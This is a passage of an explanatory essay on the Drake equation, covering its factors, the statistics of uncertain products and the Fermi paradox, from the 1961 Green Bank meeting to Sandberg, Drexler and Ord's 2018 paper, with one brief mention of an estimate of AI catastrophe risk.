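# The Drake equation and the practice of multiplying uncertain factors, from alien civilizations to AI catastrophe

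## What the Drake equation says and the statistics needed to judge it

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilizations in the Milky Way are sending signals that people on Earth could detect. The American astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). He split this question, which nobody could answer directly, into seven smaller ones whose answers are multiplied together. Writers on other subjects have since borrowed the method, and some use it to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe.

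The formula is:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy now. The definitions below follow the SETI Institute's introductory guide, *SETI 101*. The values in the last column are round numbers for a worked example, not estimates.

| Factor | Meaning | Unit | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Rate at which suitable stars form in the galaxy | stars per year | 2 |
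| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets | none | 0.5 |
| ne | Planets suitable for life, per star with planets | planets per star | 1 |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | none | 0.1 |
| fi | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence appears | none | 0.1 |
| fc | Fraction of civilizations that develop detectable technology | none | 0.1 |
| L | Average time for which a civilization stays detectable | years | 10,000 |

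Drake compared the logic to counting the students at a university. If 1,000 freshmen arrive each year and each stays four years, the university has about 4,000 students. The six factors from R* to fc multiply to give the number of new detectable civilizations in the galaxy each year, and L is how long each one remains detectable. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, combine those six factors into a single birth rate, since together they have the unit "per year". Multiplying by L in years cancels the "per year" and leaves a plain number, N. This calculation works only if the birth rate and L hold roughly steady, so N is a long-run average and the actual number at any moment varies around it.

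With the example values, 2 × 0.5 × 1 gives one suitable planet a year. The three fractions of 0.1 cut that to 0.001, or one new detectable civilization every thousand years. Each lasts 10,000 years, so N = 10.

Suppose that life is much harder to start, so that fl is 0.0001 instead of 0.1, and the other factors stay the same. N falls from 10 to 0.01, so the galaxy has no detectable civilizations nearly all the time. Reducing any of the other six factors by a factor of a thousand would have the same effect, because N is the product of all seven. Frank Drake told his daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake, that he knew the answer would be "only as good as the thing we knew the least about" (*Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, 2021). For him that was L, the length of time a civilization's signals last. People often mistake L for how long the civilization itself survives,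 but a transmitter could outlive its builders.

### Which factors anyone has measured

Astronomers can say something about R*, fp and ne. The other four, as Kipping and Lewis put it, are wholly unknown.

R* is the best-measured factor. *The Star Formation Rate of the Milky Way as seen by Herschel* (Elia, Molinari and colleagues, 2022) adds up the contributions of some 35,000 star-forming clumps of gas and dust that an infrared space telescope had mapped. It finds that the galaxy turns 2.0 ± 0.7 solar masses of material into stars each year. An average new star has about half the mass of the Sun, so roughly four stars form each year.

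For fp, *Exoplanet Science From Kepler* (2023), a review of results from NASA's Kepler telescope, gives estimates that from 30% to more than 60% of roughly Sun-like stars have planets, depending on the method and on which planet sizes and orbits are counted. The average number of planets per star is higher, around one or more, because stars with planets often have several.

ne is harder. Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, looked at a closely related quantity: the number of rocky planets per Sun-like star that orbit in the habitable zone, the band of distances where liquid water could exist on the surface. (Since this counts planets per star, whether or not the star has any, it corresponds to fp × ne.) Published values differ by more than a factor of ten. Kepler found planets by the small dip in starlight as a planet crosses its star, and its team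 wanted three crossings before counting a detection. A planet on an Earth-like orbit crosses once a year. The telescope lost its ability to point steadily after four years, so it caught too few such planets, and researchers have had to extrapolate from larger planets on tighter orbits.

Estimates of a quantity that a space telescope was built to measure differ by a factor of ten, which is a useful benchmark for judging the uncertainty in the factors that no instrument has measured.

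### The Fermi paradox

The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. Even if a civilization is unlikely to arise around any given star, there seem to be enough stars for many civilizations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, trace it to the way people fill in formulas like Drake's. Their argument relies on the statistical terms below.

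The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens, and that the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" first appeared in a 1975 paper by Michael Hart. Gray seems right about Hart, but the expectation of visitors, which is the other half of the paradox, may well go back to that lunch. Herbert York, who was there, recalled in a letter to Jones (*Where Is Everybody?*) that Fermi ran through a series of probabilities and concluded that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over.

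How surprising the silence is also depends on how thoroughly people have searched for signals. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) note that about 60 years without a signal is much weaker evidence than 6,000 years would be, and that N does not reflect how far away the civilizations are.

### From single numbers to ranges

A **point estimate** is a single number given without its uncertainty, such as "L is 10,000 years." A **distribution** gives how likely each possible value is. For example, L might have a one-in-three chance of being under 1,000 years and a two-in-three chance of being longer.

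An **order of magnitude** is a factor of ten, so 1,000 and 1,000,000 are three orders of magnitude apart. When someone's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, spreading probability evenly across the range puts most of it on the largest values. For example, someone who knows very little about a duration might treat every value from 10 to 10,000 years as equally likely. That implies a 90% chance that the duration exceeds 1,000 years, which is a strong opinion to hold with so little knowledge.

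A **log-uniform** distribution avoids this by making each order of magnitude equally likely. Spahn and Teufl use one over this same range for the average time a civilization can send and receive signals. They pick x evenly between 1 and 4 and set the duration to 10^x years. The duration is then equally likely to fall between 10 and 100 years, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. The endpoints are still a choice, and extending the range downward by a few orders of magnitude shifts a lot of probability to shorter durations.

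When the factors are distributions, N is also a distribution, usually found by **Monte Carlo simulation**. A computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies them, records the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show how likely each value of N is. Spahn and Teufl did this with 100,000 sets of values for a model of their own.

The worked example shows what changes. Keep all its values except fl, and let fl be log-uniform between one in a million and 1. N can now fall anywhere from 0.0001 to 100. It drops below 1 whenever fl is under 0.01, and four of the six orders of magnitude in the range lie there, so about two thirds of the draws give N below 1. The point estimate of 0.1 for fl sits comfortably inside the range, and it gave N = 10. (With one uncertain factor, pencil and paper will do. The simulation earns its keep when all seven vary.)

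A **conditional probability** is the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened. York recalled Fermi using such probabilities, including the probability of life given an earth and the probability of humans given life. In the Drake equation, fi is the fraction of planets *with life* that develop intelligence. Suppose one suitable planet in ten has life, and one in ten of those has intelligence. Then fi is one in ten, although only one suitable planet in a hundred has intelligence. Entering one in a hundred as fi would count the rarity of life twice and make N ten times too low.

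Factors are **correlated** if they tend to be high or low together, or if one tends to be high when another is low. For example, two factors might each be equally likely to be 1 or 0.01.

- If they vary independently, their product averages about 0.26.
- If they always match, it is 1 half the time and 0.0001 the other half, and it averages about 0.5.
- If they are always opposite, it is 0.01 every time.

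Each factor has the same distribution in all three cases. Modellers often assume that the factors are uncorrelated, as Baak and Snoek (2026) did in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* when they reran a published set of ranges for the seven factors.

Selecting draws by their result can also create correlation between factors. When Spahn and Teufl picked out the draws that made contact with aliens unlikely, a short wait for life to begin tended to go with a long wait for intelligence, because at least one of the two waits had to be long.

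### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

People with a range of estimates usually want to report one number, and the choice of average can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose five people put the probability of some event at one in a million, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

The **mean** is the sum divided by five, or 12.2%. The **median** is the middle value, 1%.

To calculate the **geometric mean of odds**, we first convert all five probabilities to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% becomes 4 to 1 and 50% becomes 1 to 1. We then multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result. Here the root is about 0.0041, and converting it back to a probability (odds divided by one plus odds) gives 0.41%.

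So the same five opinions yield 12.2% or 0.41%, thirty times apart, and no one has made an arithmetical mistake. Changing one opinion at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Change to the five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 0.41% |
| Lowest falls from one in a million to one in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Highest falls from 50% to 5% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.23% |

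The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme values at both ends, and a single estimate of one in a billion can lower it substantially.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds, rather than of the probabilities themselves, ensures that the combined chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. In *Aggregating forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain, and the same calculation for no rain gives 4.8%. With the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, the two chances add up to about 93%.

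Forecasters disagree about whether to use the geometric mean of odds at all. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the plain mean gives 5.5%. If the listener thinks that one of the experts is right, and that each is equally likely to be, then the correct probability is 5.5%, which is half of 1% plus half of 10%. The case for the geometric mean is better when each forecaster has some evidence that the others lack.

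N is a count, so it has no odds, but its mean and median differ in the same way. In the example with a log-uniform fl, the median of N is 0.1 and the mean is about 7. The gap can be far larger. Sandberg and colleagues built a distribution of N from other people's published guesses, and its median is 100 while its mean is 53 million. Someone who hears only the mean will picture a crowded galaxy, even though the distribution gives a 50% chance that N is 100 or less.

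### A count and a probability

N is the expected number of civilizations, so it can be 0.01, 10 or a million. It is not the probability that a civilization exists. If there are very many planets, each with a small and independent chance of having a civilization, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), where e is about 2.718. Baak and Snoek calculate that N = 1 gives a 63% chance of at least one civilization. The chance is above 99.99% at N = 10 and about 1% at N = 0.01. For values as small as 0.01, N and the probability are nearly equal.

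Other products give the probability of a single event directly. Each factor is the probability of one step given the earlier ones, so the result can never exceed 1. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplies such factors and gets about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. This figure concerns one event on one planet, whereas a galaxy has billions of planets on which all the steps might succeed.

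## From meeting agenda to numerical estimate, 1961 to 2017

In the summer of 1961 J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, telephoned Frank Drake, whom he had never met, and proposed a meeting about life on other worlds. The year before, at an observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, Drake had run Project Ozma, the first search for radio signals from other civilizations. The two men listed every scientist they knew who was thinking about the subject, ten in all, including themselves.

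In *The Origin of the Drake Equation* (2010), Drake recalls that he wrote the agenda because there was no one else to do it. He listed what one would need to know to find life in space and tried to rank the topics, but they all seemed equally important. It also struck him that they were "utterly independent", and that multiplying them together would give the number of detectable civilizations. According to his daughter Nadia Drake's *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2014), only R*, the rate of star formation, had a reasonably well-known value at the time.

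The topics are independent for the purpose of planning a meeting, because astronomers can discuss star formation and chemists the origin of life in separate sessions, in either order. The events are nested, since every planet with technology has intelligence and every planet with intelligence has life. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, point out that the conditional probabilities fl, fi and fc therefore multiply to the probability of technology given a suitable planet. That holds exactly, without any need for independence. Independence becomes an assumption only when people are unsure of the values and suppose that learning one would tell them nothing about the others.

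### The Green Bank meeting

Drake wrote the formula on a blackboard on November 1, 1961. His audience included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the neuroscientist John Lilly, who studied dolphins, and the chemist Melvin Calvin, who won a Nobel Prize during the meeting. By their best estimates, the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, which meant that about one new detectable civilization appears in the galaxy each year and N is about equal to L. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, closed the meeting with a toast to L: "May it prove to be a very large number."

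So the agenda had become an estimate within three days. Prediction was part of the equation's purpose, although its defenders often say that Drake never meant it to predict anything. Pearman wanted the meeting "to examine, in the light of present knowledge, the prospects" for other societies in the galaxy, according to daviddarling.info's *Green Bank Observatory*. Drake told his daughter in a fiftieth-anniversary interview, *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, that he had wanted to see whether he could quantify the number.

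The group's guesses are poorly recorded. Glade and colleagues give a set of 1961 values, taken from a memoir by Drake and the science writer Dava Sobel: 10 stars a year, half of them with planets, two suitable planets each, life on all of those, intelligence on one in a hundred planets with life, and technology on one in a hundred of those with intelligence. These multiply to 0.001, but Drake's account, from the same memoir, gives "roughly 1". With L at 10,000 years, the first product gives 10 civilizations and the second gives 10,000. The values Glade and colleagues list are probably the wrong ones, since Drake was still equating N with L half a century later.

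### How far the published values spread

By 2011 Drake's own numbers no longer gave N = L either. He told an interviewer that he would now use 10 stars a year, 0.8 for the fraction with planets, three suitable planets each (Venus, Earth and perhaps Mars), and 1 for each of the next three factors. The product is 24, so with his L of 10,000 years N should have been 240,000, but he gave it as 10,000. An error of a factor of 24 is small for this subject, but it suggests that he was remembering N = L rather than working it out from the factors.

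He reached 10,000 years by a stranger route. He supposed that 99% of civilizations are detectable for 70 years and that 1% choose to broadcast for a billion years out of altruism, which gives an average of about 10 million years. He found it "intuitively offensive" that one guess about a tiny minority should settle the answer, so he switched to the geometric mean, which he said was 10,000 years. In his example it is about 83 years. The formula needs the ordinary mean anyway, because the few very long-lived civilizations would accumulate in the galaxy and outnumber the rest. The 10,000 figure seems to have been one he found plausible, as he more or less said.

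Other people got very different totals, which tended to fall over time. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, collects some of the early ones. In 1963, the astronomer A. C. Cameron estimated two million civilizations and Sagan estimated one million, while Sebastian von Hoerner in 1962 and Eric Jones in 1981 each estimated fewer than 100.

Sandberg and colleagues describe two schools. Optimists follow Green Bank and get N ≈ L, which requires new civilizations to appear about once a year. Pessimists get N ≈ 1, which means humanity is alone or nearly alone. Both schools use the same equation and much the same astronomy, but they disagree about the factors for which nobody has data. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, complained in 1997 that perhaps no equation in the history of science had yielded values eight orders of magnitude apart, and that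 "each scientist seems to bring his own prejudices and assumptions". The dozens of estimates that Sandberg and colleagues gathered run from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8, a range of over eleven orders of magnitude. The lowest implies one civilization in about 3,000 galaxies like this one, and the highest implies one for every few thousand stars. Nearly two thirds of the estimates put N above 100.

Estimates of N differ partly because people count different things, even when they agree about the galaxy itself. Nadia Drake reports that estimates of R* rose from one or two stars a year, before 1961, to as many as five or ten, partly because astronomers began to include red dwarfs, the small, cool stars that make up most of the galaxy's stars, and not just Sun-like ones. Her father came to think that ne should include moons. L depends on the searcher's equipment as well as on the aliens. A telescope that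 could pick up cell phones would find nearly every civilization, while one that needs a deliberate high-powered beam would find very few.

### Sagan's estimate, factor by factor

The best-known estimate is probably the one in Sagan's *Cosmos*, the book of his television series. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reprinted the estimate in *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010). Sagan starts with the number of stars in the galaxy instead of the yearly rate of star formation, and ends with fL, the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technical civilization, instead of L. The two versions are equivalent if stars form at a steady rate. The running totals below use Sagan's own rounding.

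| Factor | Sagan's value | Running total | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in the galaxy | 400 billion | 400 billion | Measured, by counting stars in sample regions of the sky |
| fp | 1/3 | 130 billion | Indirect evidence, such as the moons of the giant planets and studies of double stars |
| ne | 2 | 300 billion | The solar system, the only example he had |
| fl | 1/3 | 100 billion | A guess, encouraged by laboratory chemistry |
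| fi × fc | 1/100 | 1 billion | A guess, as a middle ground between scientific opinions |
| fL, if civilizations soon destroy themselves | 1/100,000,000 | 10 | Earth's few decades of radio astronomy, taken as typical |
| fL, if 1% of them survive | 1/100 | 10 million | A guess |

Astronomers had measured only one of the equation's seven factors. They would not find a planet around another Sun-like star until 1995. Sagan called his values for the later factors "little better than guesses" and invited readers to substitute their own.

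His conclusion goes further than the table supports, though. Because N ranges from 10 to 10 million depending on fL alone, he decided that the principal uncertainty lay in economics, politics and human nature rather than in astronomy or biology. But fL is the only factor he varied, and fixing the other six at single values made it look like the only source of uncertainty. He set fl, for example, at one third. If life instead starts on one suitable planet in a billion, the same table gives about 0.03 civilizations even when 1% of them survive, and human nature hardly matters. The Green Bank group had reasoned in the same way when they toasted L.

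### Why the product looked rigorous

Drake's formula doesn't show where its values came from. Astronomers can measure R* but have no way to measure fi, yet both appear in the formula as single letters, and the answer is one number that doesn't show which inputs were guesses. Sandberg and colleagues note that people often multiply carefully estimated astronomical figures by ad hoc guesses. The careful figures can make N look more reliable than it is, but halving the error in R* barely improves the estimate if fl could be wrong by a factor of a million.

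Drake was amazed to find the equation he had written as a meeting agenda in most astronomy textbooks, "often in a big important-looking box", and in an exhibit at the Smithsonian's air and space museum. He thought these were odd places for something that had taken no deep intellectual effort. He also knew of a book on history's most important equations that put it next to E = mc². Physicists can test Einstein's equation by measuring both sides, but they can't test Drake's this way because nobody has an independent value of N to compare with the product.

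### Crichton's attack and the defences

The novelist Michael Crichton (2003) attacked the equation in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He argued that none of its terms can be known and that most cannot be estimated even roughly. Using the equation therefore requires guesses, which he called "merely expressions of prejudice". Because the result can be anything from billions to zero, he concluded that it tells us nothing, since "an expression that can mean anything means nothing". He also held that science consists of testable hypotheses and that the equation cannot be tested, so he called it "literally meaningless" and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence a religion.

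Crichton thought that by tolerating the Drake equation, scientists had loosened the standard for legitimate procedure, and that the damage had spread to public policy. His main example was the 1983 study of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke and dust from a nuclear war might cause. He paraphrased it as another long product of variables, including the number of warheads, their size and the flammability of targets, and said none of them could be determined. The comparison is loose, because the study used a computer model of the climate, the product is Crichton's own summary, and governments do know roughly how many warheads they have. Still, he was objecting to a style of reasoning in general, and he saw early that it would spread to other subjects.

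Some of the attack was already wrong when he made it in 2003. Astronomers had measured the star formation rate and had been finding planets around other stars for eight years. It also doesn't follow that an equation that "can give any value" therefore "means nothing". Distance equals speed times time, which is true and useful even to someone who doesn't know the speed. An equation with unknown inputs still rules out some combinations of them.

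Prantzos estimates that at most about 0.1 suitable planets form in the galaxy each year, counting only stars not too different from the Sun. Even if every one of them produces a technological civilization, N cannot exceed a tenth of L. If civilizations transmit for 1,000 years, there are at most 100 of them, nearly 8,000 light-years apart on average. A message and its reply would take about 16,000 years, and both parties would have stopped transmitting long before then. If they transmit for 10,000 years, there could be 1,000 civilizations some 3,000 light-years apart, and an exchange just becomes possible. Two-way contact therefore requires civilizations that transmit for about 10,000 years or more, whatever the values of fl, fi and fc. Including red dwarfs would raise the 0.1 and relax this limit somewhat.

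Crichton was less alone in objecting to the guesses than his tone suggests. Dick had complained about prejudice six years earlier. Prantzos calls assigning plausible values to get N "rather meaningless", because until a few years before he wrote, only the star formation rate could be observed. In the same passage, he calls the equation "extremely useful" as a framework.

The equation is usually defended as a way to organize thinking. Jill Tarter, an astronomer who spent her career searching for signals, called it "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance" in a 2000 magazine article, three years before Crichton's lecture. Frank Drake said that its main benefit was to organize people's thinking. The astrophysicist Sara Seager told Nadia Drake that "this isn't one you're going to solve", and she has written her own version to estimate how many planets with living biospheres the next telescopes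 might detect. Crichton conceded that untestable theories may have heuristic value. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since hardly anyone defends the numbers.

Tarter's defence of the equation as a way to organize ignorance seems right about the list of factors, but it describes less well what people did with the list. Organizing ignorance requires recording how uncertain each factor is, and a single estimate for each of the seven factors doesn't do that.

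### What one occurrence can show

Drake also disagreed with those who find the equation speculative. He called it "just the opposite" because every event it assumes has already happened at least once. Stars formed, one of them had a suitable planet, life began there, and some of it developed intelligence and the technology to communicate across space.

Our existence shows that no factor is zero, but it rules out little else. Anyone estimating how often each step happens must live on a planet where every step has succeeded. They would see one success at home whether life started on half of all suitable planets or on one in a trillion, provided there were enough planets for it to happen somewhere.

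Baak and Snoek draw a somewhat stronger conclusion from the single case. They argue that someone who sees one event should think that the expected number was probably 1 or more, and with humanity as the only data point, they take 1 as the most straightforward estimate. That estimate covers the whole observable universe, so N, the number per galaxy, is very roughly one in ten billion. When they apply their lower limit to a published set of ranges for the seven factors, the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%. Even this limit is open to the objection that nobody could have observed a universe without a civilization. It is also too low to lend much support to the high values that Drake preferred.

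He did have more specific evidence for his high values. For fl, he pointed out that life appeared on Earth about as early as it could have, which suggests that it starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues, following the physicists Brandon Carter and William McCrea, answer that observers would tend to find an early start whether life is common or rare. Intelligence took billions of years to evolve on Earth. If it usually takes that long, planets where life began late mostly run out of time before intelligence evolves, so the observers who do exist tend to be on planets where life began early. For fc, Drake said that toolmaking had led to technology at least five times on Earth. All five cases involve a single species on a single planet, so they are weak evidence of what an intelligent species elsewhere would do.

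### Distributions before 2018

Several researchers tried to improve on the point estimates. The Italian mathematician Claudio Maccone presented his version at a congress in Glasgow in 2008. His paper, *The Statistical Drake Equation*, turns each of the seven numbers into a random variable. Taking logarithms changes the product into a sum, and by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random variables tends towards a bell curve. The logarithm of N therefore approximately follows a bell curve, and N itself follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Kipping and Lewis cite this as a result that follows from the form of the equation, even when nobody can supply accurate inputs.

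The trouble is that the ranges are as narrow as the error bars of a decent laboratory measurement, though nobody has measured these quantities. In an example from the Defense Intelligence Agency's introduction, fl is uniformly distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it runs from 0.33 to 0.67. This leaves no chance that life appears on fewer than a third or more than two thirds of all suitable planets. The equivalent range for L is about 8,300 to 11,700 years.

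Multiplying the seven averages gives N = 3,500. When factors are independent, the mean of their product is exactly the product of their means, so 3,500 is also the mean of N. The document instead uses a lognormal curve with a median of about 1,740 and a mean of 4,590, and says the statistical version "increases our hopes" of finding someone. The extra thousand civilizations are no reason for more hope, because they come from using a curve that would be exact only for an infinite number of factors. The document also recommends adding more factors, on the principle that the more there are, the better.

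Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, simulated whole galaxies. His program generates stars with realistic masses and ages and gives some of them planets modelled on the 242 for which he had full data. It then assigns life to some of these worlds and moves each living world through about six evolutionary stages, averaging 800 million years each, with random catastrophes that set life back or wipe it out. The stellar part is based on good observations, but Forgan writes that the model "now enters the realm of essentially pure conjecture" when he turns to biology.

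Forgan simulated 100 galaxies for each of three hypotheses. If life needs a demanding set of conditions to begin, an average of 361.2 advanced civilizations arise, with a reported standard deviation of 2. If life begins easily but civilizations that evolve quickly tend to destroy themselves, the average is about 31,600, and if life spreads between neighbouring planets, it is about 38,000. The choice of hypothesis changes the answer about a hundredfold, while the quoted error on the first average is under 1%. (That error probably describes the average over the 100 runs, since chance alone would produce a scatter of about 19 in a count of 361.) Forgan warned readers that the results were precise without necessarily being accurate, and mentioned "garbage in, garbage out". A space-exploration website still headlined its report *361 Civilizations in the Galaxy?* (Centauri Dreams, 2009). The model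 counts civilizations that arise at any time in the galaxy's history, so even if it is right, 361 is not Drake's N.

Glade and colleagues wanted to put a standard error on N. They assumed that civilizations arise at random, at a fixed average rate, and last for a random time. After long enough, the number in existence follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of random, independent events. Its mean is the rate at which civilizations arise times their average lifetime, which is the Drake equation, and its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. With the 1961 values they used and an L of 10,000 years, N is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. With more recent values, N is 700, with a standard deviation of about 26.

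Each of those results lies far outside the other's error bars. The error bars cover only random variation in when civilizations arise and die out. They are calculated as if the birth rate and L were known exactly, even though nearly all of the uncertainty is about the birth rate.

None of this work made the silence of the sky any less puzzling. Sandberg and colleagues observe that these papers aimed at making the Drake equation more precise and did not apply their results directly to resolving the Fermi paradox. Maccone did publish a paper called *The Statistical Fermi Paradox* (2010), but it gave the same treatment to a list of ten requirements for a habitable planet and again relied on the central limit theorem. To explain an empty galaxy, a model has to give N a fair chance of being very small, and these models could not. At N = 10 the Poisson distribution leaves about 1 chance in 22,000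 of an empty galaxy, and at 700 the chance is effectively nil. In the worked example of Maccone's method, the lognormal curve puts the probability that N is below 1 at about 4 in 100 million. (Calculating directly from the seven input ranges gives roughly 1 in 3,000, because the range for ne reaches down to zero.)

Widening only the range for fl changes that. If fl is log-uniform between one in a million and 1, and the other six factors keep their averages from the example, N falls below 1 in about 36% of cases.

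## The 2018 paper that replaced single guesses with ranges

A model that allows for an empty galaxy has to treat very low values of fl, or of some other factor, as real possibilities. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built such a model in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They argue that nobody had good grounds for expecting to find other civilizations, so the lack of any sign of them is not a paradox. They posted the paper online in June 2018, and Oxford entered it as a working paper in Britain's 2021 assessment of university research.

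The argument depends on one piece of mathematics, which they introduce with invented numbers before they turn to astronomy.

### A toy example with nine factors

Suppose that nine things must all go right for a civilization to arise around a star, and that the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Someone who guesses a probability of 0.1 for each gets a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilizations. The chance that no star has one is then (1 − 10^-9)^(10^11), which is almost exactly e^-100, or 3.7 × 10^-44, so an empty galaxy would be astonishing.

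Sandberg and colleagues then replace each 0.1 with a range from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely, so each factor's average is still 0.1. When they simulate this version, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

The mean number of civilizations is 100 in both versions, because the factors vary independently. Two people can therefore agree on that average even if one considers an empty galaxy practically impossible and the other gives it a more than one-in-five chance.

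The empty galaxies come from draws in which one or more factors are very low. A factor can be at most twice its average but can easily be a tenth of it. Each factor has a one-in-ten chance of falling under 0.02, and the chance that at least one of the nine does so is 61%. The median N is only about 9, and fewer than a fifth of the draws exceed the mean of 100. The mean stays at 100 because a few draws give a very large N, up to 51,200 if all nine factors come out at 0.2.

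### Why the order of averaging matters

If N is known, the chance of an empty galaxy is e^(−N). If N is uncertain, the chance is the average of e^(−N) over the possible values of N, weighted by how likely each value is. Someone who uses point estimates averages N first and calculates e^(−average N), which is a different number.

Two possible values are enough to show the difference. If N is equally likely to be 0 or 200, its average is 100.

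- Averaging last, the chance of an empty galaxy is half of e^0 plus half of e^(−200). That is half of 1 plus half of practically nothing, or 50%.
- Averaging first, it is e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10^-44.

The gap arises because e^(−N) drops steeply at first and then flattens out. It falls from 1 to under 0.01 as N goes from 0 to 5, and after that there is almost nothing left to lose. Changing the 200 to 2,000 multiplies the average N by ten and leaves the chance of an empty galaxy at 50%. For any curve of this shape, averaging first gives too low an answer whenever there is any uncertainty about N. (Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality.)

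In *SSC Journal Club*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) illustrates the point with a coin flip. God makes ten billion alien civilizations if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, but an empty sky should surprise nobody, because it would only mean the coin had landed tails. Alexander calls the mean meaningless here. It would still matter to someone betting on the number of civilizations, but it doesn't show how surprising zero would be.

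It matters that there is only one coin. If God had instead flipped a separate coin for each of ten billion planets, the average would still be five billion, but an empty sky would be inexplicable, because all ten billion coins would have to land tails. Doubt about fl is like the single coin because chemistry works the same way everywhere. If life is extremely hard to start, it is hard to start on every planet, so having billions of planets doesn't reduce the doubt.

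Alexander was slightly embarrassed not to have thought of the argument himself and wondered why nobody had made it before. Some people told the authors that nobody in the field was so naive about the equation. Sandberg replies in a Q&A on his blog that a fair number of papers still state very confident minimum values for the probability of life, far above anything the science supports.

### Resampling the published guesses

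In the first of the paper's two methods, called **resampling**, Sandberg and colleagues collected published values for each of the seven factors. They then built artificial estimates by picking one author's R*, another author's fp and so on, and multiplying the seven values. In 30% of the draws N is below 1, and in 10% it is below 10^-10.

Sandberg and colleagues treat N below 1 as being alone in the galaxy and N below 10^-10 as being alone in the observable universe, since N counts civilizations per galaxy and there are at least ten billion galaxies. These thresholds are approximate, because a galaxy with N = 0.9 still has a 59% chance of containing a civilization. The approximation causes little error when the distribution of N covers many orders of magnitude. In the toy example, N is below 1 in about 25% of draws, while the exact probability of an empty galaxy is 21.45%.

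The lowest N that any author in the collection had published was 3 × 10^-4, but a tenth of the mixed estimates are more than six orders of magnitude below that. To explain the gap, Sandberg suggests that authors may have unconsciously chosen combinations of values that gave the total their school favoured. An author who suspects that life is rare can compensate with a high L, but resampling can pair that author's low value for life with someone else's low L.

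Very few authors supplied the low values. For fl, five estimates lie between 10^-30 and 10^-5, and all the others lie between 0.001 and 1. For fi, one estimate is extremely small, and nearly all the rest are above 0.001. The 10% figure therefore depends heavily on a few extreme guesses, while the 30% figure is less sensitive to them.

Mixing estimates can also cause errors when authors define the factors differently. One author might count the evolution of complex cells as part of fl and another as part of fi. Pairing the first author's fl with the second author's fi would count that difficult step twice, and the opposite pairing would leave it out.

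An obvious objection is that recombining guesses doesn't make them more accurate. Sandberg agrees that the published values are probably too narrow in range, and too optimistic because sceptics write fewer papers on the subject. But he says the exercise shows that even the enthusiasts' own numbers, treated as a range of opinion, leave a substantial chance of an empty galaxy. It was never meant, he says, to find the true value of N. The second method uses the authors' own judgment, which he acknowledges may also be unreliable.

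### The authors' own ranges

For six of the seven factors Sandberg and colleagues use log-uniform distributions. The reasons in the last column come mostly from Sandberg's blog.

| Factor | Range | Orders of magnitude | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | 1 to 100 stars per year | 2 | Deliberately wide, as the real uncertainty is probably under one order of magnitude |
| fp | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | Astronomers increasingly think it is close to 1 |
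| ne | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | Some "rare Earth" arguments put it below 10^-12, but recent work has moved away from them |
| fl | Based on a lognormal rate, explained below | About 200 for the rate | Nobody knows how often life starts |
| fi | 0.001 to 1 | 3 | Covers nearly all published guesses |
| fc | 0.01 to 1 | 2 | Very uncertain |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years | 8 | The equation assumes a steady state, which the galaxy is too young to have reached if L is any longer |

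Sandberg calls the result "to some degree a caricature of current knowledge". The range for fi is the least realistic. He thinks the true uncertainty about intelligence could be a hundred orders of magnitude, but says he and his co-authors kept it at three because the full range would have made many of the graphs hard to read. A wider range would have strengthened their conclusion.

### How the model treats the origin of life

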